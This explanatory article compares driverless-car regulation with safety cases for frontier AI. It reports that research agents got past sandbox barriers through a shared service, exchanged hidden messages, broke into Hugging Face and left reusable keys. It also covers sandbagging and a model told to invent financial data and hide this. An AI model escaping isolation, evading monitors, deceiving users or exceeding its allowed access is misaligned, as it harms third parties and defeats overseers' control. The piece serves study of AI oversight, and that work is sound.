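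Supporters reply that delay also causes deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. By Waymo's published rates, its cars have about 0.2 fewer crashes with serious injury or death per million miles than the human benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, suspending its entire existing service for a year would lead to roughly 40 more such crashes, if human drivers covered the same miles on the same streets and the benchmark is sound.

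That estimate is a reason to let Waymo continue on city streets, as the DMV did. The benchmark covers only surface streets, so the estimate does not apply to freeways and gives no reason to oppose California's ban there.

The reply is harder to assess for a new developer because nobody yet knows whether its cars are safer than human drivers. A fleet of 50 cars, each driving 12 hours a day at 20 miles per hour, would cover 4.4 million miles a year. If the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about 0.05 extra deaths a year, and a fleet of 10,000 would cause nearly ten. If they instead cut deaths by 80 per cent, the larger fleet would save between seven and eight lives a year, and starting the whole programme a year late could lose roughly that many.

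These numbers support starting early with a small fleet and strictly controlling its growth. The risk could still be unfair, because a fleet that reduces harm overall can create a new danger to road workers. A regulator can set a separate limit and SPI for road workers, and require the company to publish the results before it adds cars. Keeping trained drivers behind the wheel for the first months on a new type of road would also reduce the risk to other people, mostly at the company's expense.

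## Safety cases and fallbacks for frontier AI

Starting with a small fleet limits the harm an unsafe driverless car can do, but a frontier AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company developing it uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source only on 20 July.

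### How AI models differ from vehicles

An assessor can compare a driverless car with human drivers, whose crash rates are known. No such rate exists for the worst harms from AI, such as an attack that cuts off a country's electricity. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) therefore use a qualitative acceptance criterion: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They think a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet deliver. According to Lee and colleagues, a common substitute is to argue that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This argument gives little assurance if nobody ever certified those people or that software either.

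Engineers decide what a car should do before they build it, whereas AI developers train a model on huge amounts of data and find out afterwards what it can do. A good record with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, the supplier may also update that model without notice, leaving the company with a safety case for the old version.

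People also deliberately try to defeat an AI model's safeguards, whereas fog affects a car's sensors by chance. If a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from the ones that fail, so a failure rate measured on a random sample of requests will probably be too low.

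Finally, a car brakes the same way whether or not engineers are watching, but a model may recognise a test and respond differently.

### An inability argument, step by step

The simplest argument for a model's safety is that it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Buhl and colleagues gave an early sketch of this argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), but warned that it might not be sufficient or sound. Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), developed a much fuller template for applying the argument to cyberattacks.

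They divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which are familiar enough to test for, and novel attacks. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the developer has to show that it will watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency.

The developer next writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the template's main example, the AI raises a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the AI on at least the easiest risk models, assuming that an AI that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption may be wrong, since tasks that are easy for people are not always easy for AI models.

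A developer cannot test the model on a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. People at different skill levels attempt the same exercises to show what level of skill each score represents.

Suppose that non-experts with internet search solve 10 of 100 exercises and apprentices solve 40. The developer cautiously sets the limit at 25. The model, working as an agent, solves 14, and the 95 per cent interval around that result runs from about 8 to 22. (These figures are invented.) The developer can then argue in three steps:

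- The model scored below the limit, so it cannot do the exercises at apprentice level.
- The exercises are a fair stand-in for real infrastructure, so the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level there.
- The same holds for every other relevant risk model, so conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk.

Only the score is measured, so experts have to judge whether the exercises are a fair stand-in and whether the list of risk models is long enough. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose exercises that the model performs badly on.

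The score may also be too low. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. Suppose the model had one attempt at each exercise and failed 86 of them, and that each new attempt at a failed exercise would have a 5 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 50 more at each failed exercise would solve about 92 per cent of them and raise the total from 14 to about 93. The template therefore calls for evaluators to improve the instructions, add software tools and train the model further on similar tasks until more work brings little gain. Even then, a government with private training data might elicit more ability from the model, which is one reason to set the limit well below the dangerous level.

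### When the model recognises the test

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools, more attempts and more tests do not solve this problem.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will recognise every test and hide the capability. Even after an unlimited number of reassuring results, the chance that the model is dangerous is still

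(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 2.2 per cent

Only evidence about whether the model recognises tests can reduce the remaining doubt further. If that evidence lowered the 20 per cent to 2 per cent, it would fall to about 0.2 per cent.

Goemans and colleagues propose training the model on correct solutions as one check, because such training would make it hard for a model to keep underperforming. They note that this could fail if the example solutions don't suit the way the model solves problems, or if the training doesn't carry over to new tasks.

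In 2024 they considered it very unlikely that frontier models could sandbag. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting "blocking thresholds" for it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If a model lost marks for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to leave out the plan and still cheat.

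An inability argument no longer holds once the model passes the capability limit. The July attack ruled one out for the main model involved, because its agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to enter another company's working systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, but an inability argument is supposed to hold without them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, and extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. That possibility was enough to rule out an inability argument for Astra, since such an argument needs positive evidence that the model cannot do the harm.

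### Arguments from safeguards

Inability is one of four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues (2024) said a developer can use. The others are control, trustworthiness and deference. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards will stop a capable model from causing harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will behave well even when it could cause harm. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

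Later work returns to older engineering practice. The BIG argument (Habli and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole system in which people use a model and treats safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also starts from practice in safety-critical industries. A safety case applies only to the context it covers. OpenAI says the agents in July ran under reduced safeguards, so even a sound safety case for its public products would not have covered them.

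A developer can use the harm-rate formula for a monitor and a fallback to estimate the risk that remains under a control argument, but only if the safeguards fail independently. OpenAI's test environment had several barriers between its agents and the internet. The agents got past them through a software-package service that many workloads shared, and they also used it to exchange messages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that controls must overlap and be independent, and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

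It is especially hard to claim that barriers will fail independently against a capable agent. An agent skilled and persistent enough to get through one barrier is more likely than average to get through the next, much as hard inputs made separately written programs fail together. The monitors could also be a common cause of failure. OpenAI uses AI models to review the reasoning and actions of other models, and a reviewer trained in a similar way could miss the same things.

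OpenAI now tests its barriers by having its strongest models attack them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes gaps including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Closing these gaps makes the environment safer. But if today's strongest model found no gaps, that would be weaker evidence that the environment could contain a stronger model, and developers use these environments to train stronger models.

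### Arguments from trustworthy behaviour

If a model reliably did what its developer wanted, gaps in the barriers would matter much less. OpenAI's disclosures make such reliability hard to claim currently. On 16 September it published six reports of misbehaviour in training and evaluation, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. One model put a file of research data on the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. Another left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. The reports describe individual cases and give no frequencies, so they show that such behaviour happens but not how common it is.

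Ordinary testing could support only a modest claim. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 representative tasks without misbehaviour would put the rate of misbehaviour below one in 1,000. If agents carried out a million tasks a day, that limit would still allow up to 1,000 cases a day. Most would probably be minor, but the tests would not show how many were serious.

Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, has agreed to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims it will assess:

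- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong evaluations and staged attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding no subversion is reassuring only if reviewers would have noticed it. Suppose OpenAI reviews 300,000 internal tasks and finds no subversion. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of attempts is one in 100,000 tasks if its monitors detect every attempt, but one in 10,000 if they detect only a tenth of them. To measure the detection rate, Apollo would need examples of known subversion, and models trained to misbehave for this purpose may be easier to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted.

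### What OpenAI has put into practice

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

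The document offers guidelines for such safety cases, not a finished argument about a particular model. Its recommendations include removing tasks that reward cheating, keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and building alarms that automatically pause a run. It covers only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by staff or customers. Goemans and colleagues' template, by contrast, covers only the decision to deploy. It sets out an argument from the top-level claim down to the evidence but contains no results for a real model.

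OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before it moves to outside users. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this wording does not make review mandatory, so some decisions could go unexamined by either body.

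Outside review is only beginning. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, with access to models, training data and monitoring systems, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish material based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence for it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

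Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of reviewers but objects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Altman's promise followed a similar pledge by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The agreements also do not appear to let a reviewer stop a training run. By the standard the Nimrod case suggests, the reviewers have expertise and some access to the evidence, but no authority to withhold approval.

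OpenAI has since proposed that every laboratory demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

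### The July attack as a test of the fallbacks

OpenAI could have stopped the agents weeks before they reached Hugging Face. Its technical report gives the following sequence.

| Date (2026) | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents gained access to the internet, and an internal team observed forbidden access | Agents were still exchanging messages through the shared service in late June |
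| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI took it offline, changed the settings and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route | No alarm led to a response |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No alarm led to a response |
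| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and cut network access |

The monitor worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the people who could have triggered the fallback decided against it. Staff had noticed the agents' message exchange in early July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

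Restarting on 7 July was a separate mistake, similar to Waymo's return to the freeways. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents were still trying to get out, and they found another flaw in the same service. A rule like the European one for stopped cars would have required OpenAI to confirm before restarting that the cause was gone, and the cause included the agents' behaviour as well as the software flaw.

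Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's public account, that it had caught and contained an autonomous agent. A safety case for the evaluations could not have relied on the victim to stop the attack, because a less capable victim might not have noticed it.

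OpenAI has since made pausing the default. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

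OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But the engineers knew about this incident when they built the monitors, and recorded agents cannot change their behaviour in response to the monitors. OpenAI also replayed misconduct by a model built for long tasks and found that the new safeguards missed some actions, all of which it judged minor.

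A real incident on 20 September is better evidence. During training, a model used an error in the network settings to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this was a single case, and the alert came after the model had reached the internet.

### What each fallback can do

A refusal is the smallest fallback, since the model declines a request and nothing else changes, but it may not be safe. After the July attack, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models in their investigation but were refused because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and used it to reconstruct about 17,600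 logged events. The refusals could have delayed the defence without helping to stop the attack.

A filter can have this effect even if it seems accurate. Suppose one cyber request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 95 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of legitimate ones. It then refuses about 105 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. Checking users' identities beforehand can reduce these mistaken refusals, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a trusted-access programme for defenders.

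Instead of refusing a suspicious request, a provider can send it to a less capable model. The user still gets an answer, and the provider can defend the arrangement with an inability argument, which holds only if the weaker model cannot do the harm. However, legitimate investigators also get weaker help when they may need the best available.

Suspending a model's tools limits what it can do without switching it off. After the incident, OpenAI paused research work in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, abilities the agents had needed to attack Hugging Face. It then restored the work case by case. But taking tools away from an agent in the middle of a task can be hazardous. If the agent is moving a hospital's records to a new system, stopping halfway may leave some records in neither place. The developer then needs a fallback more like an aircraft's, which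 completes or reverses the current step before it stops.

A pause in training is closer to a reactor shutdown, because a stored model does nothing until someone runs it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology report. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident.

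These pauses cost money and can delay safety research that uses the same computers. Each pause also stops only one company's models. OpenAI complains that it was put at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

Withholding a release protects customers, but the withheld model may still have access to company code, internal messages and computers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had and had not done, and at asking for permission before continuing tasks. But most of the damage in July came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

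### When stopping comes too late

A stop prevents a particular harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to shut down < time until the harm is done

OpenAI has greatly reduced the last of the three delays, the time it takes to shut a model down. After the July attack, it took until 29 July to find and shut down the last active version of the research model and its close relatives. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's new Control Room can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own off switch. Eliminating the remaining shutdown delay would save at most 35 seconds, while detecting a problem and deciding to act can together take an hour.

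In July, an alert within an hour could have prevented the break-in. In September, the agent only had to send a question to a public chatbot, which takes seconds. If it had sent out confidential data instead, an alert after 15 minutes would have helped OpenAI investigate but would not have recovered the data.

Agents can also leave behind access that still works after they are stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found access keys that the earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. To reach a safe state, OpenAI had to remove accounts, replace keys and rebuild machines as well as stop the models.

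Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its keys. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or data, but the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI could look for copies in the accounts the agents had used, but some of the agents' results had passed through public websites, where other people could have saved them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, can no longer shut it down. Goemans and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and redistribute such a model, so its safety case has to anticipate more dangers before release. They also list the developer's commercial interest in keeping a model on the market as a reason to doubt that it would shut the model down in time, even when it could.

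For harms that take seconds, the safety case has to rely on preventing the first step. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access. This removes the easiest route for a leak. But the September model was not supposed to have internet access either, so the safety case still depends on how well the isolation holds.
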